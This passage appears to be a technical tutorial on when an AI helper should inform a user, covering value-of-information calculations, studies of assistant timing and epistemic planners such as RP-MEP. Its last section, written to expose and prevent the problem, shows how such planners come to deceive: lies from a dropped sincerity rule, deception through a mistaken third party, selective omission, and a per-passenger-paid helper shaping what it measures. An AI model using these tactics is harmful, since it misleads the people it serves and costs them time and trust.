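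The calculation also covers only one trip. If line 2 has room all week and Alice remembers what she heard, the same minute of talking has an expected value of about 76 minutes over five mornings.

The helper has to use her costs because clock time can be misleading. If a 20-minute ride on line 2 feels like 45 minutes to her, a helper that counted clock minutes would think it had saved her 20 minutes by getting her onto that line, when by her own costs she would have lost 5.

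### When the helper may be wrong about the bus

Now let the helper be unsure about line 2, with probability q that it has room. If Alice goes to the stop and finds the bus full, she walks after all and loses L minutes on top of the 40. With p as the probability that she thinks the bus is crowded, the value of telling her that it has room becomes

V = p[20q − L(1 − q)] − 1

which is positive when

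q > (L + 1/p) / (20 + L)

If a wasted trip costs her 10 minutes, telling pays from a q of about 0.38. But a crowded bus stop might bring on a panic attack. If a failed attempt counts as 60 minutes in all, telling pays only from about 0.77. (That this equals the probability that she thinks the bus is crowded is a coincidence.)

Being wrong about Alice matters much less here than being wrong about the bus. Lowering p from 0.77 to 0.56 only raises the first threshold from 0.38 to 0.39. The threshold changes a lot with L, how bad a failed trip would be for Alice, and the helper may know little about that.

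The lower threshold also causes a problem when the helper thinks the bus is probably full. At a q of 0.4, the formula still favours getting Alice to act as if the bus had room, but the inform action requires the speaker to believe what it says, so the helper can't just say "line 2 has room". It can sincerely say that there is a 40% chance of room, which lets Alice apply her own L. She would go if she puts a wasted trip at 10 minutes, and walk if she puts it at 60.

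Sometimes the helper should find out more before speaking. If q is 0.7 and L is 60, persuading her to go has an expected value of −4.1 minutes, so silence is better. If the helper can look up a live seat count and speak only when the bus has room, the expected value is 0.7 × 14.4, or about 10 minutes. The lookup is worthwhile if it delays her by less than that.

### Telling, asking or doing

Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, weigh the benefit of informing a partner against the harm to one's own task when partners don't know each other's plans. In their example, two cooks are preparing a dinner. One learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms, but she doesn't know whether her partner is making a mushroom dish or a salad. Going to find him could ruin her own entrée, so whether to tell him depends on how likely his recipe is to contain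 mushrooms.

They represent her uncertainty with a probabilistic recipe tree. Some nodes list steps that are all required, such as an appetizer and an entrée. Others list alternatives with a probability for each, such as 0.7 for mushroom puffs. A small tree covers nine possible dinners without listing each one. The saving grows quickly. With n recipes per dish, m steps per recipe and d levels of detail, the tree's size is of the order of (nm)^d, while the number of complete recipes is of the order of n^(m^d).

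To decide whether to tell her partner something, the cook predicts which recipes he would choose with and without the news. She tells him if the expected improvement is large enough to justify the effort of communicating. Before asking a question, she works out how each possible answer would change her recipe and weights the improvements by the probability of each answer. She can also act instead of speaking, for example by buying the tomatoes he is missing, if that would improve the dinner enough to justify the errand.

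Kamar and colleagues tested these rules in Colored Trails, a board game in which players spend coloured chips to reach goal squares. Only one of the two players could see hidden traps. Averaged over 500 games, the rules for telling and asking did at least as well as always telling or never communicating, at every message cost and level of uncertainty they tried. Telling worked best when the player who saw the traps had a good idea of which chips the other held. When the traps changed often, letting the other player ask worked better.

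The rules maximise the utility of the group, which suits two cooks making one dinner. This could go wrong for Alice, because a message that took 5 minutes of her time and saved her husband 10 would count as help. Her helper should therefore maximise her utility instead of the group's.

#### The value of a question

*Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) defines the value of a question as the expected cost of the plan without asking, minus the expected cost once the answer is known, averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost of the question.

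They also narrow down when to ask. If a robot is fetching a tool for a worker whose destination it doesn't know, asking can help only while the worker's movements haven't revealed the destination and the robot's next step depends on it. To estimate how long the worker's goal will stay ambiguous, they compute the expected number of steps until the worker does something that rules out one of two goals.

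In simulations with 50 workstations, this method did about as well as simpler rules when long questions were penalized no more than short ones, and much better when the penalty grew with each workstation named in a question. Each layout requires several hours of computation beforehand. The method assigns values to questions about a teammate's goal, and Macke and colleagues only conjecture that it would extend to sharing beliefs.

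The definition itself applies to Alice's case. If the helper doesn't ask her anything, its best option is to tell her both facts, which is worth 16.5 minutes. If it first asked why she walks and got a reliable answer, it could tell her only the one fact she lacks, or nothing, which would be worth 17.5 minutes before subtracting the time for the question and answer. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the whole exchange takes less than about 1.1 minutes, so the helper may as well tell her both facts.

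#### Speaking now or later

A helper following any of these rules can speak too soon, because the rules compare speaking now with staying silent and omit the option of speaking later. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes that option. In a POMDP, an agent can't see the full state of the world. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and follows a policy that minimises the expected total cost of the whole task. In a communicative POMDP, messages are also actions, each with its own cost. The helper can then work out that it should wait five minutes for the next seat count before speaking.

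The difficulty is computation. Kamar and colleagues point out that in decentralised versions, where several agents each act on their own observations, the joint policy grows exponentially with the history of those observations. Considering a single helpful remark means revising the whole policy. According to Macke and colleagues, a standard version by Goldman and Zilberstein also plans for every agent from one shared model, but Alice's helper can't set her policy for her.

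### GOMA: speaking when a fact would change the plan

Practical systems take shortcuts in deciding when to speak. In *GOMA*, Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that looks for differences between its beliefs and a person's, and speaks about those that matter to her goal. For each fact it knows, it simulates the person's plan with and without that fact. The reward for telling her is how much the fact would change the probabilities of her actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two plans, minus a fixed penalty for speaking. The assistant sends the message with the highest reward, or none if every reward is negative. It scores questions the same way, by how much the answer would change its own plan.

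This filters out facts that make no difference, but it measures how much a message changes Alice's choice rather than how much it helps her. If a message raises the chance that she takes the bus from 5% to 95%, the divergence is 2.65 whether the bus saves her 20 minutes or 1. Ying and colleagues describe the divergence as a stand-in, since a message's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate directly. Here the helper can compute the minutes saved, because Alice has few alternatives and their durations are known.

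In a simulated kitchen called Overcooked, two cooks in separate rooms had to finish the parts of a meal at about the same time so that nothing went cold. The score counted steps, messages and cold food, so lower was better. It was 58.1 with GOMA and 65.1 with an assistant that never spoke. An assistant that reported every finished task and regularly asked about progress did worse than the silent one, scoring 72.0.

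In VirtualHome, a household simulator, one of the comparison assistants mentioned objects at random, regardless of what the person was trying to do. With simulated people, this was slightly better than saying nothing, because the assistant occasionally mentioned something useful. With 12 real participants, the advantage disappeared because they had stopped paying attention to the assistant.

### ProToM: choosing what to suggest, and to whom

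Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProToM*, combine goal inference with a calculation of expected gain. Their program watches two people who have separate goals and advises one of them when that would help the other. At each step it does the following:

1. For each person, it keeps a small set of guesses about what she believes, based on what she can see. Within each guess, it updates the probability of each possible goal by Bayes' rule whenever she acts.
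2. It lists the suggestions that are physically possible, such as passing a tomato across the counter.
3. For each suggestion and each combination of goals, it simulates both people's plans with and without the suggestion and counts the steps saved. It averages these savings using the goal probabilities.
4. It speaks only if the best suggestion saves more than a set number of steps and would change what the person does by more than a second threshold.
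5. It adds a reason from a template, for instance that the other person is making a salad and can't reach the lettuce.

The second threshold keeps the program from telling people to do what they are about to do anyway. The expected saving assumes that people follow the advice.

The researchers used two environments. In Doors, Keys and Gems, players collect gems behind locked doors and can see everything. Suggestions are to unlock a door or hand over a key. In their version of Overcooked, players see only the room they are in, and suggestions are to pass an item or pick up a different one. Both environments included scenarios where advice was unnecessary, scenarios where it was useful, and scenarios where one player couldn't finish without it. "Speedup" below is the time taken without advice divided by the time with it, minus 1, so a speedup of 1 means twice as fast.

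| Environment | Adviser | Both players finished | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys and Gems (20 scenarios) | ProToM | 100% | 0.52 |
| | o3 | 95% | 0.16 |
| Overcooked (21 scenarios) | ProToM | 100% | 1.17 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 0.20 |
| | o4-mini | 90% | 0.16 |

ProToM sent fewer than one message per game on average in both environments. The language models chose from the same list of suggestions, and most sent more. They often misjudged what the players wanted, and sometimes where things were. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. ProToM also knew the full state of the game and had a planner that could simulate the players, which an assistant in somebody's home wouldn't have.

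Eighteen people then played Overcooked in pairs, with ProToM, with GPT-4o and with no adviser. The stronger reasoning models were too slow for this, with o3 averaging 49 seconds per step. Pairs finished every game with ProToM and 66% of games with GPT-4o. The speedup was 0.75 with ProToM and −0.28 with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's advice was worse than none. The two advisers sent similar numbers of messages (1.27 per game for ProToM and 1.50 for GPT-4o), but players ignored 5 of ProToM's messages in total and 10 of GPT-4o's. Players also rated ProToM higher for helpfulness, for the content and amount of its advice, for its explanations and for understanding their goals.

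Advice was useful or necessary in every scenario in this study, so the study can't show whether people would have found ProToM suitably quiet when they needed no help. In the simulations where players needed no help, a version that was given the players' true goals spoke more than the ordinary one and slowed them down. Bortoletto and colleagues blame the thresholds, which they had tuned on a small set of examples.

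ProToM would need two changes to work as Alice's helper. It counts the steps of both players together, so its advice may slow one player to help the other. Its messages also mostly recommend actions, whereas Alice needs to hear that line 2 has room.

### How language-model assistants time their remarks

Later tests let the assistant decide when to speak as events unfold. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people chatted in small groups about research or plans for a trip. They then wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped, and marked the best moment and the acceptable period for posting each one. Fifteen models read the conversations one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post a given message. The decision to post was final.

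The models chose a moment that some participant considered best for 19.0% of messages, and for 57.8% when they could read the whole conversation first. Nearly all their mistakes were speaking too early. Of their live decisions, 46.4% came before the message was acceptable to anyone, and 1.0% came too late for everyone. In the models' written reasoning, 92.8% of the justifications for speaking were that the message was relevant at that point, and only 0.14% weighed whether to wait. In terms of the bus calculation, the models checked only that V was positive.

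Part of this follows from the set-up. If 20 turns go by before a message becomes acceptable, an assistant with a 3% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn will speak too early 46% of the time. People who had not been in the chats did the same task live, and spoke too early in 39.7% of cases and at a best moment in 23.7%. They made only 192 decisions, so their lead over the models may be due to chance, and the best model reached 32.8%. The chat participants also judged with hindsight, which nobody has in a live conversation.

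Participants rejected very few of the messages outright, so this test concerns when to speak more than whether to speak. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tested both. A small language model played a student solving problems, and larger models played teachers who read its reasoning as it appeared and could intervene once. The teachers intervened in 90% of cases, on average after 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

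On a set of brain teasers, human teachers intervened in 74% of cases and the models in 94%. The models also intervened earlier, about one quarter of the way through, compared with about three quarters for the humans. When the models could see the student's finished answer and whether it was right, they almost never interrupted a student who was going to succeed. They could recognise needless help after the fact, but they still intervened when they were unsure whether it was needed.

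An assistant that hardly ever speaks avoids needless remarks, but it is no better than one that speaks too often, because it misses moments when it should speak. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), a system called Dispider made fewer unwanted interventions than others while watching video, but scored only 1.09% on F1, which also penalises missed moments.

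### Errors and how they show

**Telling Alice what she knows.** A needless message wastes a minute, but the greater harm may be that Alice stops reading the messages, as GOMA's participants did with the assistant that mentioned things at random. If one needless remark makes her 10 percentage points less likely to read the next useful one, she loses another 1.4 minutes on average. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) treats a user's attention as a budget for the whole task, to be used where it matters most. The sign of this error is that Alice repeatedly does what the helper had predicted she would do without the message.

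**Speaking too late.** Suppose the bus stop is next to Alice's home and she has walked for t minutes when the message arrives. Going back and riding takes t + 20 minutes, while carrying on takes 40 − t, so the bus saves her 20 − 2t minutes. Allowing for the chance that she walks for another reason, telling her is worthwhile only for about the first 9 minutes. If the message comes too late, she may believe it and sensibly keep walking. A helper that ignores the timing could then conclude that she likes to walk, and never mention the bus again. *PRISM* (2026), a method that weighs the penalty for a false alarm against the penalty for a missed chance to help, keeps both constant during an interaction. The paper lists this as a limitation, because missing a chance becomes worse as a deadline approaches.

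**Passing on stale facts.** The helper's seat count can go out of date as the bus fills. If line 2 had room at the last count and has a 5% chance of filling up in each hour since, the probability that it still has room drops below 0.77 after about 5 hours. After that, the helper shouldn't send Alice there if a failed trip would delay her by 60 minutes. She would discover the error when she reached a full bus, too late to avoid the wasted trip. The helper can prevent this by checking again just before she leaves, and by sending a correction if the bus fills after it has spoken. To do so, it needs a reasonable estimate of how fast things change. Kamar and colleagues note that an agent asks needlessly if it overestimates how much the world changes, and fails to ask when it should if it underestimates this.

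**Teaching Alice to wait to be told.** If the helper always mentions a bus with room, Alice has less reason to check for herself. She also starts to take its silence to mean that the bus is full, so on a morning when its connection is down, she will walk even if there is room. A calculation for a single trip leaves this effect out. The nearest evidence comes from Teo and colleagues, who gave their simulated student a new problem that needed the same skill as one it had received help with. Compared with a student who had seen no earlier problem, its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code debugging and +4 in brain teasers, and none of these changes was a reliable gain. A language model can't grow dependent over months as a person might, so this shows at most that help with one problem need not carry over to the next. The helper could test whether Alice has learned to wait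 by seeing whether she checks the buses less often on days when it is unavailable than she did before she had a helper.

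## Computing plans that contain informing actions

The bus domain has so few actions that one can find the 21-minute plan by hand, but in a larger domain a program has to search for the plan. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that plan existence, the question of whether any sequence of the available actions reaches the goal, is undecidable in multi-agent epistemic planning. This means that no program can answer the question correctly in finite time for every problem. A planner that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever. According to Bolander, plan existence is undecidable even with only two agents and no actions that change the physical world.

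### Why the search may never end

In classical planning, 10 atoms allow at most 2^10 = 1,024 states, so a planner can in principle visit them all and stop. Epistemic states have no such limit, because the same physical situation can appear in many worlds that differ only in what people believe. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2019) gives an example of two agents exchanging messages that may get lost. Suppose the helper texts Alice and the text arrives. She now knows the news, but the helper doesn't know that she does. When she replies, she doesn't know whether her reply arrived. The first state has two worlds, and each delivered message adds another, without limit.

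Plan existence is undecidable because actions can read and rewrite these growing structures, so a planning problem can use them as memory and imitate an arbitrary computation. Unlimited growth alone wouldn't be enough. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves undecidability using a puzzle about tiles. Each tile has one string of digits on top and another below, and the aim is to line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. For example, placing 0/01 before 11/1 gives 011 in both rows. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether such a line exists. The proof translates the puzzle into a planning problem where some actions add a tile to two chains of worlds, one for each row, and others remove matching digits from the ends. The goal is reachable exactly when the tiles have a solution, so a program that could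 always decide plan existence could also decide the puzzle.

The proof settles the previously open case in which preconditions contain beliefs about physical facts but no beliefs about beliefs, and no action has a physical effect. Plan existence is decidable if preconditions and effects mention only physical facts. But this restriction would remove B_Alice room(2) from the precondition of ride(2), so plans would not need an action that informs Alice. A practical planner that uses informing actions therefore has to be limited in some other way.

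### What RP-MEP gives up

Shvo and colleagues use a planner called RP-MEP, short for "restricted perspectival multi-agent epistemic planning". Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) describe its three restrictions in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*.

The program plans from the helper's viewpoint. Every statement is something the helper believes, so the program can leave out the B_Helper in front. It also plans as if it controlled the other agents' actions. For example, it will schedule ride(2) once Alice believes she can board, without checking that she would choose to, so the helper still has to plan as she would and compare the result.

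**RP-MEP can't represent beliefs that contain "or".** Muise and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each look at a secret in an envelope. If Bob looks first and then sees Alice look, RP-MEP concludes that he knows what she believes. If Alice looks first, RP-MEP can't reach this conclusion, because Bob would have to remember that she believes one thing or the other and combine this with what he sees later. Similarly, a helper might see Alice check the seat display before it learns the seat count itself. When it later learns the count, it can't work out that she already knows, so it may plan a needless message. Muise and colleagues write that "knowing whether" something is so is by far the most common "or" belief in their applications.

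**A limit on belief depth.** The modeller sets the largest number of belief operators that a statement may contain.

With finitely many atoms and agents, these restrictions leave finitely many statements and therefore finitely many states. RP-MEP can then translate the whole problem into a classical planning problem and pass it to an existing planner.

### Compiling the bus domain

The translation turns each statement into a fluent, a fact that actions can switch on or off. Besides "believes", it uses "considers possible", which means "doesn't believe the opposite". For room(2) and Alice's beliefs about it, this gives six fluents:

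| Fluent | Before inform(2) | After inform(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 has room | On | On |
| Line 2 has no room | Off | Off |
| Alice believes that it has room | Off | On |
| Alice believes that it has no room | On | Off |
| Alice considers it possible that it has room | Off | On |
| Alice considers it possible that it has no room | On | Off |

A classical planner treats these as six unrelated switches. It would let Alice believe that the bus has room and that it doesn't. The compiler prevents this by adding effects to each action. For inform(2), it works like this:

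1. The modeller's own effect switches on "Alice believes that it has room".
2. Whatever Alice believes, she also considers possible (axiom D), so the compiler adds an effect that switches on "Alice considers it possible that it has room".
3. Switching on a statement switches off its negation. This removes "Alice considers it possible that it has no room" and "Alice believes that it has no room".
4. Switching off a statement also switches off anything that would imply it. Here this changes nothing further, but in other actions it stops a deleted belief from following again from one that remains.

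The three preconditions of ride(2) are now ordinary fluents, so an optimal classical planner, given the costs in minutes, returns inform(2) followed by ride(2).

The compiler adds another effect when the helper doesn't know whether an action will work. Suppose the message convinces Alice only if she trusts the helper, and the helper doesn't know whether she does. After sending it, the helper can't assume either that she believes the bus has room or that she still believes it doesn't. The compiled action therefore removes her old belief without adding the new one, so the precondition of ride(2) still doesn't hold.

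RP-MEP also allows actions with several possible outcomes, such as asking Alice whether she thinks line 2 has room. The solution is then a policy that specifies what to do after each answer. Muise and colleagues assume that an action repeated often enough will eventually produce each of its outcomes, and they acknowledge that this is untrue of questions. Taken literally, the assumption allows a policy in which the helper keeps asking Alice until she says yes, and then sends her to the bus. The modeller can prevent this by allowing each question only once.

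### Counting the fluents

For m atoms, n agents and at most d belief operators in front of an atom, the number of fluents is

2m × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)^d)

The factor is 2m because each of the m atoms can appear negated or unnegated. Each operator is either "believes" or "considers possible" for one of the n agents, which gives 2n choices. With 10 atoms and 2 agents, the total is 20 × 21 = 420 for depth 2 and 20 × 1,365 = 27,300 for depth 5.

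Some of these statements are equivalent, such as "Alice believes it" and "Alice believes that she believes it". Merging neighbouring operators of the same agent would leave 260 and 2,500 fluents. But Muise and colleagues report counts for Corridor, one of their test domains, that are always 40 more than the unmerged formula gives, so a modeller should expect the larger numbers.

A better way to reduce the number of fluents is to mark facts that everybody always knows. RP-MEP then stores one fluent for each of these facts and none for beliefs about it. In the bus domain, Alice's location could be marked this way, but the room on each line could not. If 8 of the 10 atoms were always known, the total number of fluents at depth 5 would fall from 27,300 to 5,468.

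### Running times

Shvo and colleagues measured how long it took to resolve a discrepancy between two agents' beliefs about a plan, with compilation included. These are average times in seconds for their search-and-rescue domain and three standard planning benchmarks:

| Domain | Depth 2, 2 agents | Depth 3, 3 agents | Depth 5, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 1.93 | 2.31 | 1,552 |
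| Driverlog | 1.51 | 3.77 | 473 |
| Depots | 20.93 | 37.41 | 4,028 |
| Logistics | 47.19 | 59.33 | Out of memory (32 GB) |

In search and rescue, the plans that used communication averaged two actions at every depth, so longer plans don't explain the increase from 2 seconds to 26 minutes. But the number of agents grew with the depth, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

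Muise and colleagues varied the number of agents and the depth of nested beliefs separately in Corridor, where agents walk between rooms and announce a secret to whoever is within earshot. Compiling and solving took 0.82 seconds with 3 agents and a depth of 3, 16 seconds with 7 agents and the same depth, and 59 seconds with 3 agents and a depth of 5. With 5 agents and a depth of 5, the compiler took nearly half an hour to produce 222,262 fluents, and the planner then ran out of memory.

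Long plans caused much less trouble. In another set of problems, three or four agents had to search for survivors and decide what to tell each other. RP-MEP found plans of up to 73 actions, and no problem took longer than about 26 seconds.

#### How deep informing needs to go

Ordinary informing needs a belief depth of 2. The helper has to represent what Alice believes about the bus to notice that she is mistaken and to predict what she will believe after the message. Alice's decision to board depends on the bus, not on anybody's beliefs about it.

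A plan needs a depth of 3 when it depends on what one person thinks another believes. The robot in the rescue scenario needs this depth to correct Mary's mistake about where Bob thinks the kit is. Muise and colleagues found that most interesting uses need a depth of only 1 or 2. Shvo and colleagues give this as 2 or 3 because they include the helper's own operator. Anyone setting the limit in RP-MEP needs to know which count applies, since one unnecessary level can multiply the number of fluents several times.

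Sometimes a plain fact can replace a nested belief. It is enough to tell the friend who is waiting to walk with Alice that she is taking the bus today. The friend doesn't need to hear that Alice now believes line 2 has room, so the nesting depth stays at 2.

### Other planners

#### Searching over possible worlds

Some planners store the possible worlds themselves, usually in a Kripke model. They can represent "or" beliefs, and deeper nesting doesn't multiply their fluents, but they have to rebuild the model for every action. Muise and colleagues compared RP-MEP with EFP 2.0, a planner of this kind, on problems where four agents spread secrets by moving between rooms. With two goals, RP-MEP took 0.46 seconds and EFP 2.0 took 39 seconds. With four goals, RP-MEP took 0.47 seconds and EFP 2.0 took 45 minutes. With eight, RP-MEP still took about half a second, while EFP 2.0 reached the one-hour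 limit.

Part of this gap comes from facts irrelevant to the goals. With those facts removed by hand, EFP 2.0 solved the first two problems in 0.67 and 100 seconds. The comparison also comes from RP-MEP's developers, although one of EFP 2.0's developers helped run it.

In these problems, agents never revise a belief once they hold it. EFP 2.0 could model false announcements only if they didn't override what the hearers already believed. The message from Alice's helper is true but does override a belief, so a modeller should test that case first with any planner of this kind. Researchers understand well how to update knowledge in a shared Kripke model, and *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) turns to revising beliefs.

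*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) keeps the Kripke model but limits how deeply the planner reasons. After each action, the algorithm replaces the state with the smallest one that agrees with it on every statement up to the chosen depth. A long chain of worlds in which the same facts hold can shrink to a single world. Every plan the algorithm returns is correct, and it finds a plan whenever one exists within the limit. Raising the limit step by step eventually finds a plan if one exists, but without a limit the search may again never end. In the worst case, each level of depth adds another level of exponential growth to the running time. Actions whose conditions mention beliefs also use up depth as the plan proceeds, so a long plan may need a higher limit than its goal alone requires.

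#### Working out beliefs from what agents see

The perspective approach, which Hu develops in a 2025 thesis, does not store nested beliefs. The planner works out what an agent believes from what she could see, and only when a precondition or goal refers to that belief. Broadly, the agent believes that things are as she last saw them. Handling deeply nested beliefs therefore takes little computation. The approach suits a robot that watches people move around a kitchen, but it suits Alice less well because her belief about line 2 may come from hearsay or one bad experience. The modeller would have to invent an observation to account for that belief, and treat the helper's message as something Alice sees.

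#### Learning where to search

Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained a neural network to estimate how many actions separate a state from the goal. The network takes the state's Kripke model as input, in the form of a graph, and the planner uses the estimates to try the most promising states first. The training data came from searches of smaller problems where the planner had already found the goals.

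On test problems from the domains it had trained on, the learned version typically examined 64 states, against 242 for a plain search that tried all shorter plans first. It still took 1.0 seconds against 0.9, which Briglia and colleagues attribute to unoptimised software. It solved 59 of the 66 problems, and the plain search solved 61. The learned version also can't guarantee the shortest plan, and its plans were typically seven actions long instead of six. A helper that speaks only when speaking saves Alice time needs to know that its plan is the quickest, or at least how much slower than the quickest it might be.

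#### Limiting the number of messages

*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that reason about each other's beliefs, compiles belief goals into classical planning differently. It creates a separate informing action for each statement an agent may need to pass on, and each use of one consumes a token. In its example, an agent with two tokens puts a bowl on a table. It uses the first token to tell another agent so, and the second to tell that agent that it knows the bowl is there. The tokens set a hard limit on messages, whereas Helpful Information Sharing only penalizes them. This limit would suit a helper that may send Alice one text each morning. The translation checks whether a task has a solution but doesn't simulate how agents observe things.

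### Choosing a planner and checking the encoding

In a domain as small as Alice's, one can write the few belief fluents by hand and use any classical planner that supports action costs instead of an epistemic planner. RP-MEP is worthwhile when there are many facts to tell or several people to keep track of, as long as a belief-nesting depth of 2 or 3 is enough and no important belief contains "or". If the helper must represent that Alice knows whether the bus is full even though the helper doesn't know, a Kripke-model planner is the better choice, provided it passes the test of correcting a false belief. The perspective approach is worth trying when people's beliefs come mainly from what they see.

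Changing planners later can take a lot of work. When Muise and colleagues converted a problem of under 100 lines for use with MEPK, a planner that handles "or" beliefs, it grew to over 12,000 lines because they had to write out inferences that RP-MEP adds automatically. *E-PDDL* (2021) proposed a standard language for epistemic planning problems, and the International Planning Competition's epistemic track for 2026 has its own common language.

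Most mistakes in an encoding show up in a small problem with a known answer. For the bus domain, the answer is to tell Alice about line 2 and let her ride, in 21 minutes. Other results point to particular faults:

| The planner returns | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| ride(2) alone, 20 minutes | Boarding doesn't depend on what Alice believes |
| walk, 40 minutes | The planner is counting actions instead of minutes, or the modeller has swapped Alice's belief about line 2 with the helper's |
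| inform(1), ride(1), 16 minutes | The helper can say things it doesn't believe, and boarding doesn't require that the bus actually has room |
| The helper looks up the seats, then Alice rides without a message | The modeller has made Alice aware of everything the helper does |
| The helper repeats a question until Alice says yes | The planner treats her answer as chance |

RP-MEP can also check a plan that the modeller supplies. It should accept inform(2) followed by ride(2) and reject ride(2) alone. If the modeller deletes inform(2) from the domain, the planner should return to the 40-minute walk. If Alice still takes the bus, some other action is giving her the belief. The modeller can also raise the depth limit by one and run the planner again. If a faster plan appears, the old limit was too low. When RP-MEP finds no plan, none exists within its restrictions, but a plan that relies on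 an "or" belief might still work.

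## How a planner that informs can come to deceive, and constraints against it

In the bus domain, a planner can return faulty plans such as inform(1) followed by ride(1), which takes 16 minutes, five fewer than the correct plan. In this plan, the helper lies to Alice by telling her that line 1 has room when it knows the line is crowded.

The planner returns it when the modeller has dropped two requirements: that the speaker believes what it says, and that line 1 actually has room. A modeller could have a decent reason for dropping the second. A crowded bus still takes passengers, and what keeps Alice off it is her belief that it is crowded. So boarding might seem to require only that she is at home and believes there is room. The planner then compares three plans:

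- Walk: 40 minutes
- Tell her truthfully that line 2 has room, then ride(2): 1 + 20 = 21 minutes
- Tell her falsely that line 1 has room, then ride(1): 1 + 15 = 16 minutes

The planner returns the lie, although nobody gave it the goal of deceiving her. It represents both remarks as one-minute actions that give her a belief, and the false belief happens to be the one that lets her take the faster bus.

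In reality, Alice gets to the stop and sees the crowd. If the wasted trip takes 10 minutes, she arrives at work after 1 + 10 + 40 = 51 minutes, 11 minutes later than if the helper had said nothing. She may also stop believing the helper. The planner doesn't account for this because its inform action always works.

Restoring the requirement that the bus has room removes this lie, but the helper can still have reason to tell others. Suppose Alice knows that line 2 has room but walks because a ride on it feels like 45 minutes to her. A helper that counts clock minutes could falsely tell her that the footpath is closed. She would then take line 2 and arrive in 21 minutes instead of 40. But the trip would feel like 46 minutes to her, so by her own measure she would be 6 minutes worse off than if she had walked.

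### What the sincerity rule leaves open

Restoring the sincerity precondition blocks both lies. But the precondition only requires speakers to believe what they say, so a plan can satisfy it and still leave Alice with a false belief. The simplest case is an honest error, as when the helper passes on an old seat count.

A plan can also deceive someone through a speaker who believes the falsehood. RP-MEP plans as if it controlled every agent, and it checks the precondition against the beliefs of whoever is speaking. Suppose Alice's husband wrongly thinks that line 1 has room, and the helper knows he is wrong. "The husband tells Alice that line 1 has room" satisfies the precondition because he believes it. If boarding depends only on Alice's belief, the planner can schedule his remark and recover the 16 minutes. To prevent this, the modeller should require that the helper also believes every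 message in the plan.

A planner can sometimes deceive just by choosing who hears a true remark. In Grapevine, a test domain that Muise and colleagues use, agents move between two rooms and announce only secrets they believe. Yet one of the goals suggested for it is a misconception, in which an agent is wrong about what another agent believes. An agent could try to create one by announcing a secret while a third agent is in the other room. If that agent assumes nobody has heard the secret, he is wrong about what the listeners believe.

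A speaker can also mislead by leaving out where a claim came from. Torres (2021), in *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games*, describes a fantasy game in which Aisha, an army officer, wants to recover an artifact she has hidden in another squad's quarters. She tells her commander that the patrol believes an approaching squad has a spirit with it, but hides that the report comes from an unreliable source. Because her past reports were accurate, the commander treats the spirit as almost certain and plans to leave for some ruins to find a book that would help against it. Torres worked the scenario out on paper and had not yet implemented the planning. The scenario still shows that a rule about belief covers little, since the commander was misled mostly by what Aisha didn't mention.

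### Persuading a listener who knows the method

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can influence a listener by choosing what to investigate, even if the speaker reports everything it finds and the listener knows exactly how it investigated.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the prosecutor prefers. Without an investigation, she always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants.

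He can do better with an investigation that has two outcomes, g for "looks guilty" and i for "looks innocent". Let a guilty defendant always produce g, and an innocent one produce g with probability x. When the judge sees g, Bayes' rule gives

P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x to be at most 0.3, and so x to be at most 3/7. The prosecutor chooses 3/7. The investigation then produces g with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

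No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to the 0.3 she started with, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0. Since every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, the share of convictions can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5.

The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. If she acquits everybody, she is right 70% of the time. With the investigation, she correctly convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty, correctly acquits 40% and wrongly convicts the other 30%, so she is still right 70% of the time.

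#### A helper paid per passenger

Suppose a bus company pays Alice's helper for every passenger it brings to the line 2 stop. In this version, Alice knows that line 2 has room on 30% of mornings. (In the main example she gives room a probability of zero, which no evidence can change for a Bayesian.) A wasted trip adds 20 minutes to her 40-minute walk, so she is willing to go if the chance of room is at least 50%. At 50%, she expects to take 20 minutes half the time and 60 the other half, which averages to the same 40 minutes as walking.

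The helper could count the seats when the bus is about to reach her. Instead it counts them when the bus leaves the depot. Suppose there are free seats at the depot on every morning when there will be room at her stop, and on 3/7 of the other mornings. Over 100 mornings, leaving out the minute for the message, this gives:

| Free seats at the depot? | Room at her stop? | Mornings | What Alice does | Minutes each |
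|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | Goes to the stop and rides | 20 |
| Yes | No | 30 | Goes to the stop, then walks | 60 |
| No | No | 40 | Walks | 40 |

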